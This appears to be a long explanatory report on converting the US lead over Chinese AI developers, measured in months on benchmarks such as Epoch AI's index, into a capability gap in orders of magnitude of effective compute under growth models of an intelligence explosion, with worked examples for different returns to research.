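# How a months-long US lead in AI turns into a capability gap under models of an intelligence explosion

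## What a lead in months is and what an intelligence explosion would be

Developers in the United States build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and Chinese developers reach the same level some months later. This delay is the leader's *time lead* over the follower. An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and progress speeds up sharply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics and staff of several AI companies, describes it as compressing years of advances into months or less.

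During an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could be worth years of progress at today's pace. The lead could also vanish if the follower learned quickly enough from the leader. Economists and AI researchers have built quantitative models of such a period, which can be used to estimate the capability gap that a given lead would produce.

### Chips, software and effective compute

AI developers make progress in two ways. Hardware progress means using more computing power, or *compute*, by acquiring more and better chips. Software progress means getting a more capable model out of the same chips, through better training methods, better data and better work on the model after its main training run. Researchers express software progress in terms of compute. If a new technique lets a developer reach the same capability with a third of the compute, software has become three times as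 efficient. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, defines *effective compute* as training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 units of compute. A year later, the developer trains a new model on 400 units, using software that needs only a third as much compute for the same result. Matching the new model with the old software would take 1,200 units. The developer's effective compute has grown twelvefold, because physical compute grew fourfold and efficiency threefold. A factor of ten is one *order of magnitude*, or OOM, so effective compute grew by slightly more than one OOM in a year.

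Those figures are close to those behind a common rule of thumb. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) multiply compute growth of 4.2 times a year by software gains of 3 times a year and round the product to ten. They estimate that about three orders of magnitude (OOMs) separated GPT-2 from GPT-3, and that about three more separated GPT-3 from GPT-4.

One OOM a year now looks conservative. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with data up to November 2026, shows that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Ho's best guess for software is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, that interval gives total growth of 1 to 2.4 OOMs a year. Much of the spread comes from improvements made after the main training run, which are hard to measure from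 outside. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year without these improvements and more than thirtyfold with them.

The measure is also inaccurate for some software improvements that help more at larger scales, because it treats each improvement as worth the same factor at every scale. Epoch AI cites experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. An improvement of this kind is worth more to the country with more compute, even if both countries know about it.

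### Months apart and capability apart

The *capability gap* is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's at a given moment, measured in OOMs of effective compute. The same time lead produces a larger capability gap when AI progress is faster. Similarly, two runners one minute apart are separated by about 170 meters if both run at 10 kilometers an hour, and by about 330 meters if both run at 20.

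AI progress works the same way. At one OOM a year, a six-month lead is a gap of half an OOM, or slightly more than threefold. If both countries moved along the same path at five OOMs a year, an unchanged six-month lead would be a gap of 2.5 OOMs, or about three hundredfold.

A lead in clock time is easy to confuse with a lead in ideas. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even a fairly gradual acceleration could leave one party far enough ahead to dominate the world. Early in 2021, Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdrew a central step of that argument because it had confused the two kinds of lead. The correction uses a toy model in which each project progresses in proportion to the number of ideas it can use, and can either keep a new idea secret or share it.

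If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader's stock of ideas pulls further ahead while its lead in clock time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If only a tenth of the leader's new ideas come from its own work and the rest are public, the public ideas act like a strong wind pushing both cars. The front car still gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply because the wind speeds up the car behind at the same moment.

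A lead can grow in orders of magnitude while it shrinks in months, so two forecasters who seem to contradict each other may only be using different units. The capability gap matters for judging what one side's AI could do to the other's defenses on a given day, while the lead in months matters for judging how long the leader could pause for safety work without losing first place.

### The feedback loop

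The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Twenty years later, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how quickly this could happen, as Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Computing speed at the time doubled about every two years. If AI did the research behind those doublings, each doubling would also double the speed of the researchers. The first doubling would take two years, the second one year and the third six months, so an infinite series of doublings would finish within four years.

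Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinite part of Solomonoff's sketch, since any real process would run into limits first. More seriously, the sketch omits that each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Economists have studied this problem in other industries, from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken an ever larger research effort. Most of the 2025 and 2026 models of an intelligence explosion start from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and add AI systems to the research workforce.

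Better AI speeds up progress by supplying more and better researchers, while harder problems slow it down. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) conclude that an intelligence explosion would not "unquestionably" follow, as Good claimed it would. Even if AI did all the research, progress could still fade if ideas became harder to find faster than the AI workforce improved. The models express the balance between these two effects as one number, the returns to research effort, or *r*.

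In the loop Chan and colleagues describe, AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. They also estimate how large that workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and in one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do 20 million researcher-days of work every day, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. Twenty million researchers also would not work thousands of times as fast as a few thousand, because they would duplicate one another's efforts, wait for training runs to finish and compete for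 chips to test their ideas.

The loop already exists in a weak form. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would sustain an acceleration without growth in compute or human staff if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. That is below the threshold, but the estimate relies on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity. In a 2026 note for the evaluation organization METR, two of the same researchers say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

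According to the same note, people use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution of AI to AI research, for a contribution strong enough to make growth accelerate, and for AI research done entirely without people. A company that announces recursive self-improvement may therefore mean only that AI contributes to its research, not that people are no longer involved.

### Why software would move first

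Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops through which AI could improve AI: better software, better chip designs, and more factories making chips. The loops take very different amounts of time. Training a new frontier model takes about three months, and improving an existing one takes much less. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many new chips as already exist would take about a year. New chip factories take years to build, as do the data centers that house the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data center, the largest class, takes about two years.

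Because of these delays, most of the models look at a *software intelligence explosion*, a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. A follower with fewer chips could not make up the shortage during a lead of three to twelve months, so it would have to go through the explosion with roughly the hardware it had at the start. For the same reason, Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would most likely happen first in the United States, where most AI chips and most of the leading developers are.

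Most of the models measure time from *full automation of AI research*, the point at which AI can do every task in the field as well as the best human researchers. It has to be every task because a single one that only people can do may hold up all the others. Cunningham and colleagues use a related term, "automatability", for AI that can make improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company might reach that point and still keep its staff because of regulation or slow organizational change.

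Full automation has not arrived, but companies are moving toward it quickly. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showing that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A follower some months behind would presumably reach full automation some months after the leader. Most of any new gap would open during those months, when only the leader would have an automated workforce.

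### Would a small lead grow or disappear?

Some expect small leads to compound. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds in part that once AI systems alone determine the pace of research, the gap between the leader and the rest can only widen, at an ever faster rate, so even a narrow initial lead becomes insurmountable. Ord is more guarded but warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues write that, in the military field, a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

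Skeptics expect leads to erode as rivals imitate the leader. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes US policy for assuming that an AI lead lasts. The United States has roughly ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, but the article argues that it still has no durable advantage in capability. One reason may be that followers need less compute than the leader did. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the compute needed to match an existing level of capability may halve every two months. That figure depends on weights the analyst chose by judgment, but even a much slower decline would help a follower a great deal.

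However, not all know-how spreads between companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, and infers that a meaningful part of software efficiency stays inside the company that found it.

The dominance doctrine is too strong. If research gets harder faster than the AI workforce improves, progress slows after automation, and a constant lead in months becomes a shrinking gap in orders of magnitude. The case for erosion relies on evidence from years when people did most of the research and rivals could study the leader's products. That evidence may not carry over to an intelligence explosion, because companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, and several generations might pass before a rival saw any of them. Neither expectation holds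 in general, and what happens to a particular lead depends on how strong the feedback is, how long it lasts and how much knowledge leaks.

The calculation starts with the US lead in months and a formula that converts it into orders of magnitude (OOMs). The formula requires values for the returns to research effort and for the explosion's speed and ceiling. The calculation then adjusts for the chips that experiments use, China's smaller stock of chips, and whatever the follower can copy, buy or steal. The last steps are to work through leads of three, six and twelve months, compare the results with a simulation of two rival economies, and check current data for signs that the US lead has begun to compound.

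## Measuring the US lead in months

Benchmark results come in points or percentages, which analysts have to convert into months. They usually draw a trend line through the best US scores over time and find when the line passed the follower's current score. The lead is the time from that date to the release of the follower's model.

### From points to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index suits this method because it puts all AI systems on one scale. Epoch AI fits a statistical model to the benchmark results. The fit gives each AI system a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, so success on a hard benchmark counts for more than success on an easy one. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which makes a straight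 trend line meaningful.

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer. That rate is the slope of a line Epoch AI fitted to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, the last in June 2026. The best Chinese model in Epoch AI's September 1 data is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. It scored 157.3, a level the line passed around February 10, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind.

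The difference in points leads to the same answer:

lead in months = 12 × (frontier trend − follower's score) ÷ (trend growth in points per year)

The line, extended a few weeks past its last data point, was at 163.4 on July 16, 6.1 points above Kimi K3. At 14 points a year, that gap is equivalent to 5.2 months.

An analyst can also measure the lead from the release dates of actual US models instead of a fitted line. Kimi K3's score falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out on February 5 with 156.2 points, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on March 5 with 158.6. Counting from the weaker model gives a lead of 5.3 months, and counting from the stronger one gives 4.4. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) prefers fitted lines because they depend less on when individual models happen to be released, although they can hide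 a recent change of pace.

These results agree more closely than the data justify. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7 points. The line gives a lead of 7.3 months at the bottom of that interval and 3.1 months at the top, not counting error in the line itself.

The number of months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, so a 6.1-point gap would have meant a lead of a full year. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and added that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

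### Looking backward and looking forward

All of these figures measure how long ago US developers were at the level Chinese developers are at now. Strictly, the time lead is how long Chinese developers will take to reach the present US level. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate. If Chinese developers improve more slowly, the time lead is longer than these figures suggest.

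In July 2026 scaling01 estimated both the backward-looking and the forward-looking lead. The backward-looking lead was 4.4 to 5.3 months when counted from neighboring US models and 6.1 months on fitted lines. For the forward-looking lead, scaling01 estimated a score of 161 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. If the Chinese trend continues, it reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14 months. This estimate is probably somewhat too long because the calculation used a preliminary score for Kimi K3 that was almost two points below Epoch AI's later one, and a higher score would bring the crossing date forward.

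### Estimates from governments and analysts

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar figure with its own tests. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose the benchmarks in advance, weighted the five fields equally and kept two of the test sets private. It then estimated one capability level per model, much as Epoch AI does, and concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which performed similarly to GPT-5, was about eight months behind.

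On Epoch AI's trend line, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about nine months behind, but Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier, was only 7.6 months behind. Two separate measurements therefore put the US lead in the spring of 2026 at close to eight months.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), also at Epoch AI, found a shorter lag for open-weight models in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Anyone can download and run these models, and the strongest are mostly Chinese. The average lag since January 2026 is four months, and the average difference is 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months of progress, so the method of measurement can change the answer by about three months even within one index.

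The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, but only on cyberattacks. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it performed significantly below the best US models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models. On 41 tasks involving real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the best US models took full control of the target about 20 times and Kimi K3 never did. The institutes called these results preliminary, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 relies on a single benchmark.

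Their written findings contain no figure in months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), interprets them as showing a lag of about six months in cyber capabilities and estimates that China is six to eight months behind overall.

Other observers thought that Kimi K3 had almost closed the gap. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the model had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months.

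Much of the support for this view came from another index, published by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which gives greater weight to office work and coding by AI agents. On that index, scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind neighboring US models, or 2.9 months on fitted lines. In the same week, it was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's index is the better guide to general capability because Epoch AI infers the difficulty of each test from the data and covers a wider range of skills.

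### The autumn revision of the Artificial Analysis index

In July 2026 the top three models on the index were within three points of one another, and Kimi K3 was third with 57 (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23. It scored 55 on the version of the index then in use, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and two points above three other US flagship models (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

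Artificial Analysis then revised the index at the end of October. Raschka (2026) lists its four equally weighted parts as knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The new version includes more realistic software engineering, harder reasoning and more private test sets. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) describes the early December ranking in *美国大模型为何再度领先*. Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 65 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon had 62 each. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47.

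The difference grew from three points to 18 within six weeks. Part of the change comes from the revision, since Kimi K3.1 Pro scored eight points lower even though the model was unchanged. Another part comes from new US models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which did not exist in October. Separating the two effects would require scores for the same US models on both versions. Converting the 18 points into months would also require knowing when a US model would first have scored 47 on the new tests.

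祁 considers the revision reasonable because a model's value now lies more in long, difficult work than in answering questions, and the older tests may have hidden a real difference. That is plausible, and it fits CAISI's results on private tests. On the Progress Index, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a US model 93 days after that model did (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). The December ranking is good evidence that the United States is clearly ahead, but weak evidence of how far.

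### How the lead has changed

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts put the US lead at three years or more, Chow reports. The lead has since been months rather than years, but it has not shrunk steadily. The table applies Epoch AI's trend line to seven models, each the highest-scoring Chinese model when it was released.

| Chinese model | Release | Score | Date the US trend passed that score | Lead in months |
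|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | November 2024 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | March 2025 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | April 2025 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | June 2025 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | August 2025 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | November 2025 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | February 2026 | 5.1 |

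The first figure is the least reliable, because the line begins only four months before DeepSeek-R1. The lead was 4.3 months if counted from o1-mini, the record-setting US model that DeepSeek-R1 had overtaken. Even so, the lead grew during 2025, peaked in the spring of 2026 and fell by about two and a half months by July. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also found a shrinking gap between open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity tests during the year.

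The US lead has shown signs of widening since July. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in August and scored below Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index. By mid-September Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index as US companies released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). By December no Chinese model was in the top ten. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had a strong result in October, which makes the trend less certain than a comparison of July and December alone would suggest. Determining whether the change reflects AI-accelerated research or only the timing of releases requires data on the pace of progress inside the companies.

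### What bends the number

Release dates alone can move the lead by several months. The trend line rises smoothly, but a country's best public score changes only when a developer there releases a better model. Kimi K3 was 5.1 months behind the line on the day it came out. Four weeks later, no Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had scored higher, so the best Chinese score was six months behind. The lead grows by one month per month until the day of the next such Chinese release, when it drops. Headlines tend to appear on that day, when the lead is smallest.

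The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 ranked first, ahead of Claude Fable 5, in a contest where people judge web pages' design and code. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 solved about 39%, while some US models solved close to 90%. Developers can choose the tests that favor them. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, 24 concerned vision or agents, and scaling01 found that none covered cybersecurity or seriously tested mathematics. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched US models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but matched US models eight months old on CAISI's own suite.

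A developer can also tune a model to well-known tests, which raises its scores more than its usefulness. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the gap between open and proprietary models may be larger than the index shows. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may have a similar effect if it transfers tested skills better than untested ones. CAISI's results fit this pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within a few points of GPT-5.5 on three public mathematics contests, but on a private test of translating programs between languages it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%.

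These distortions mostly make the lead look smaller than it is. Release timing can make it look larger or smaller, since a new US model makes the lead look larger until Chinese developers release a competing one.

### Unreleased models

Companies use their best models internally before they sell them. According to scaling01, Anthropic employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. That was six weeks before the company announced it and more than three months before the public release of Claude Fable 5, which scored about the same. If the February version was already as good as the announced one, Anthropic had a model that scored about 161 roughly two and a half months before the public trend line reached that level in mid-May.

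Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and much less is known about them. If both sides released every model after the same delay, public scores would give the right lead. Otherwise a correction is necessary:

internal lead = public lead + US release delay − Chinese release delay

If the public lead is five months, and US companies wait two and a half months to release a model while Chinese companies wait one, the internal lead is six and a half months. scaling01 suspects that US companies wait longer because they test more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month to the lead. That is a guess, but US companies are more likely than Chinese ones to have the longer delay, because Chinese developers gain publicity by releasing quickly, and in 2026 US companies had legal and security reasons to hold back their strongest models.

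For an intelligence explosion, the relevant lead is the time between the dates when the two sides' best internal models can first do all AI research. Automated researchers would work inside the company that built them, so each side's acceleration would begin once its model reached that point, whether or not anybody outside had seen the model.

General scores are only a proxy for that lead, because the two dates depend on skill at AI research. Chinese models have had mixed results on the relevant skills. scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which researchers need for their experiments. But on a test of engineering judgment that appears with Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 17% and the best US model scored 51%. Full automation requires every research skill, so a follower's weakest skills would determine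 when it got there. This is a reason to take the longer estimates seriously.

### The range for the calculation

The rest of the calculation uses leads of three to twelve months, with six months as the central case. Most broad estimates for 2026 lie between five and eight months. Three months matches the top of the uncertainty interval for Kimi K3 and the smaller leads on the Artificial Analysis and Progress indexes. Twelve months allows for the eight-month public lead that CAISI found, plus a US release delay several months longer than the Chinese one. It also covers the forward-looking estimate of 11 months. If either side's pace changes before research is automated, the actual lead at that point could fall outside this range.

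## Converting months of lead into a capability gap

Converting a lead of three to twelve months into a capability gap requires knowing how much progress the leader makes in that time.

### A follower on the same path

The simplest case is a follower that travels the leader's path a fixed number of months later. It passes through the same levels at the same speeds, and only the dates differ. If the lead is six months, the follower is now where the leader was six months ago, so the gap is whatever the leader has gained since then:

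capability gap today = leader's level today − leader's level one lead ago

Both levels are in OOMs. The formula holds for any path, steady or explosive, and requires no theory of how AI research works.

With a six-month lead, the capability gap equals the progress the leader made in its last six months, so it widens when the leader speeds up and narrows when the leader slows down. Even as the gap widens, the follower still reaches each level six months after the leader did, because it is on an earlier, slower part of the same path. If software improvements run out and the leader hits a ceiling, the follower reaches the same ceiling six months later and the gap falls to zero.

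The size of a capability gap also depends on the scale used to measure it, unlike a lead in time. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating. But Elo is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so their strength has grown exponentially. If two programs stayed the same number of Elo points apart as they improved, the difference in their strengths would grow, but a six-month lead would be six months on either scale.

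*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* uses a toy model in which secret ideas accumulate exponentially. A fixed time lead therefore gives the leader a growing advantage in the number of ideas but a constant advantage in orders of magnitude (OOMs). The gap in OOMs widens only if progress is faster than exponential.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, distinguishes the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. The two are equal if the follower keeps pace entirely through its own research, so a follower six months behind catches a halted leader in six months. A follower that depends on learning from the leader takes longer, because there is less left to learn as the gap closes. The paper's main scenario assumes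 a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, and the model fits both figures only if 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's knowledge. That percentage is derived from the assumptions, not measured, but the mechanism is general, so a follower six months behind that had relied on the leader would also need more than six months to close the gap after the leader reached a ceiling.

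### The growth equation

The formula converts a path into a gap, so the next requirement is a path. Most of the models take one from the equation at the center of Jones's 1995 growth model:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. The constant δ (delta) sets the overall productivity of research. *L* is research labor, the amount of work that people or AI systems do at a given time.

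The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The exponent β (beta) is above zero and measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. If β were zero, a constant workforce would improve software by the same percentage every year. With β at 0.5, the same workforce improves software at only a tenth of the original percentage rate once the software is a hundred times better.

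After full automation, AI systems supply the research labor, and the amount they supply depends on the chips available to run them and on how efficiently the software uses those chips:

L = C × A

Here *C* is the stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Putting this into the growth equation and dividing by *A* gives the proportional growth rate *g*:

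g = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

In a software intelligence explosion, *C* is fixed, so only the last term changes. Better software enlarges the workforce, but the remaining problems are harder, so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

The returns to research effort, *r*, express the same comparison as a ratio. Suppose research labor grows at a steady rate, as it roughly did when people did the work. Software can then improve at a steady rate only if the increase in L^λ exactly offsets the increase in A^β. Each doubling of labor therefore supports λ/β doublings of software. With labor growing steadily, cumulative research input doubles as often as labor does, and so:

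r = λ/β

This matches the definition of *r* as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

The equation treats research labor as a single quantity, which is a strong simplification. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that it implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's alternative, AI has to both take over a growing share of research tasks and do more work per chip on the tasks it already performs. Each kind of improvement has its own returns, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates. Progress is limited if people still have to do a crucial task, however many copies of a model are running, or if there are only enough chips for a few copies of a model that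 can do almost every task.

The objection is weaker after full automation. No human-only tasks remain by then, so only the returns to efficiency still matter in Tadepalli's model, and the condition for acceleration is the same as in the simpler equation.

Ord cautions instead that the equation describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labor, not in intelligence, because *A* measures efficiency. Automated researchers could also work on making their successors smarter, so Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound.

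### Below, at and above 1

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy model to show the effect of *r*. In the model, one AI system that can do all AI research writes one paper a month, and two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such systems.

Suppose every doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling takes six papers, which two systems write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four systems write in four and a half months. The number of papers needed grows faster than the number of systems, so progress slows down but never stops. Tripling corresponds to an *r* of about 0.63.

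If each doubling requires twice as many papers as the last, the larger workforce exactly offsets the extra difficulty, so every doubling takes two months and *r* is 1.

If each doubling requires only one and a half times as many papers as the one before (an *r* of about 1.7), the second takes 1.5 months and the third about 1.1. The doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number would fit into eight months.

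The growth equation behaves the same way because its exponent, λ − β, equals β × (r − 1). As software improves, the growth rate falls if *r* is below 1, stays constant if *r* is 1, and rises if *r* is above 1. Tadepalli proves that in the model with two kinds of improvement, the same threshold applies to the lower of the two returns. Estimates of *r* for AI lie on both sides of 1.

Ord shows that when *r* is above 1, capability becomes infinite by a finite date only if feedback is treated as continuous. Real feedback comes in rounds, because someone has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. If every round takes at least some minimum time, capability cannot become infinite by any date, although growth can still be faster than exponential. The equation is therefore least reliable near the date it gives for infinite capability, which is also when it produces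 the largest gaps.

### Two quantities called r

Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for 1 + λ − β, the whole exponent on *A* in the combined equation. Progress accelerates when that exponent is above 1, which happens exactly when λ/β is above 1. The two quantities therefore always give the same result for whether progress accelerates, but usually different results for how strongly.

With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, the ratio λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.25. A reader who used Ord's 1.25 as the ratio, with the same β, would calculate that the six-month lead in the example below produces a gap of about 0.8 OOM after a year and a half, instead of 2.35 OOM. From here on, *r* means λ/β.

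### A six-month lead, worked through

This example illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast. Both sides have the same fixed stock of chips, so the capability gap comes entirely from software. The value of β is 0.5. The leader has been progressing at one OOM a year when it reaches full automation at time zero, and it continues from that pace. The follower takes the same path six months later, so the gap at time zero is 0.5 OOM.

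Take an *r* of 1.5, which makes λ 0.75 and the exponent λ − β 0.25. If *x* is the number of OOMs the leader has gained since full automation, its pace in OOMs a year is:

pace = 10^(0.25x)

Solving this equation gives the pace and the level at any time *t*, in years:

pace = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.576t)

x = −4 × log10(1 − 0.576t)

The number 0.576 is 0.25 times the natural logarithm of 10.

The pace has doubled after 0.87 years, when 0.576t reaches 0.5. By then the leader has gained 1.20 OOMs. The follower, half a year behind, has gained 0.41 OOM, as the leader had at 0.37 years. The gap is 0.79 OOM, or about sixfold.

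The pace has risen tenfold after 1.56 years, when 0.576t reaches 0.9. By then the leader has gained 4.00 OOMs. The follower, still exactly six months behind, is where the leader was at 1.06 years, at 1.65 OOMs. The gap is 2.35 OOMs, or more than two hundredfold.

With an *r* of 1, λ equals β and the pace never changes. The leader gains half an OOM in every six months, so the gap stays at 0.5. With an *r* of 0.7, λ is 0.35, the exponent is −0.15, and the level follows a slowing curve:

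x = 6.67 × log10(1 + 0.345t)

After 1.56 years the leader has gained 1.25 OOMs and the follower 0.91, so the gap has shrunk to 0.34 OOM, a factor of slightly more than two.

| Years since the leader's full automation | Gap if r = 0.7 | Gap if r = 1 | Gap if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 OOM | 0.50 OOM | 0.50 OOM |
| 0.50 | 0.46 OOM | 0.50 OOM | 0.59 OOM |
| 0.87 | 0.41 OOM | 0.50 OOM | 0.79 OOM |
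| 1.56 | 0.34 OOM | 0.50 OOM | 2.35 OOMs |

Most of the widening comes late. With an *r* of 1.5, the gap grows by less than 0.1 OOMs in the first six months after automation and by more than 1.5 OOMs in the last eight months of the table. If the explosion ended early because software reached its ceiling, most of this widening would not happen.

The size of the gap depends on β as well as *r*, because the acceleration depends on β × (*r* − 1). If *r* were still 1.5 but β were 0.3, the gap after 1.56 years would be about 0.9 OOM. Projecting a path from an estimate of *r* therefore also requires an estimate of β or λ.

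A company that suddenly had millions of automated researchers would probably start at a much faster pace than before, whereas the example assumes that full automation changes only how the pace develops afterward. Forethought works through a case in which software had been doubling about every six months, then doubles in one month when full automation arrives. With an *r* of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days.

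A six-month lead on that path gives different results from those in the table. Before automation, the lead is worth one doubling of software, or 0.3 OOM. When the follower reaches full automation six months after the leader, the leader has completed almost four more doublings, and the gap is about 1.1 OOMs. The gap then shrinks to about 0.65 OOM by the 300th day after the leader's automation. A capability gap can therefore more than triple even if *r* is below 1, because the pace of progress jumps at automation and the low returns narrow the gap only afterward.

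### When the lead grows in months

So far the follower has always taken as long as the leader to climb from one level to the next. If it takes longer, the lead grows in months as well:

lead at a given level = starting lead + follower's climbing time − leader's climbing time

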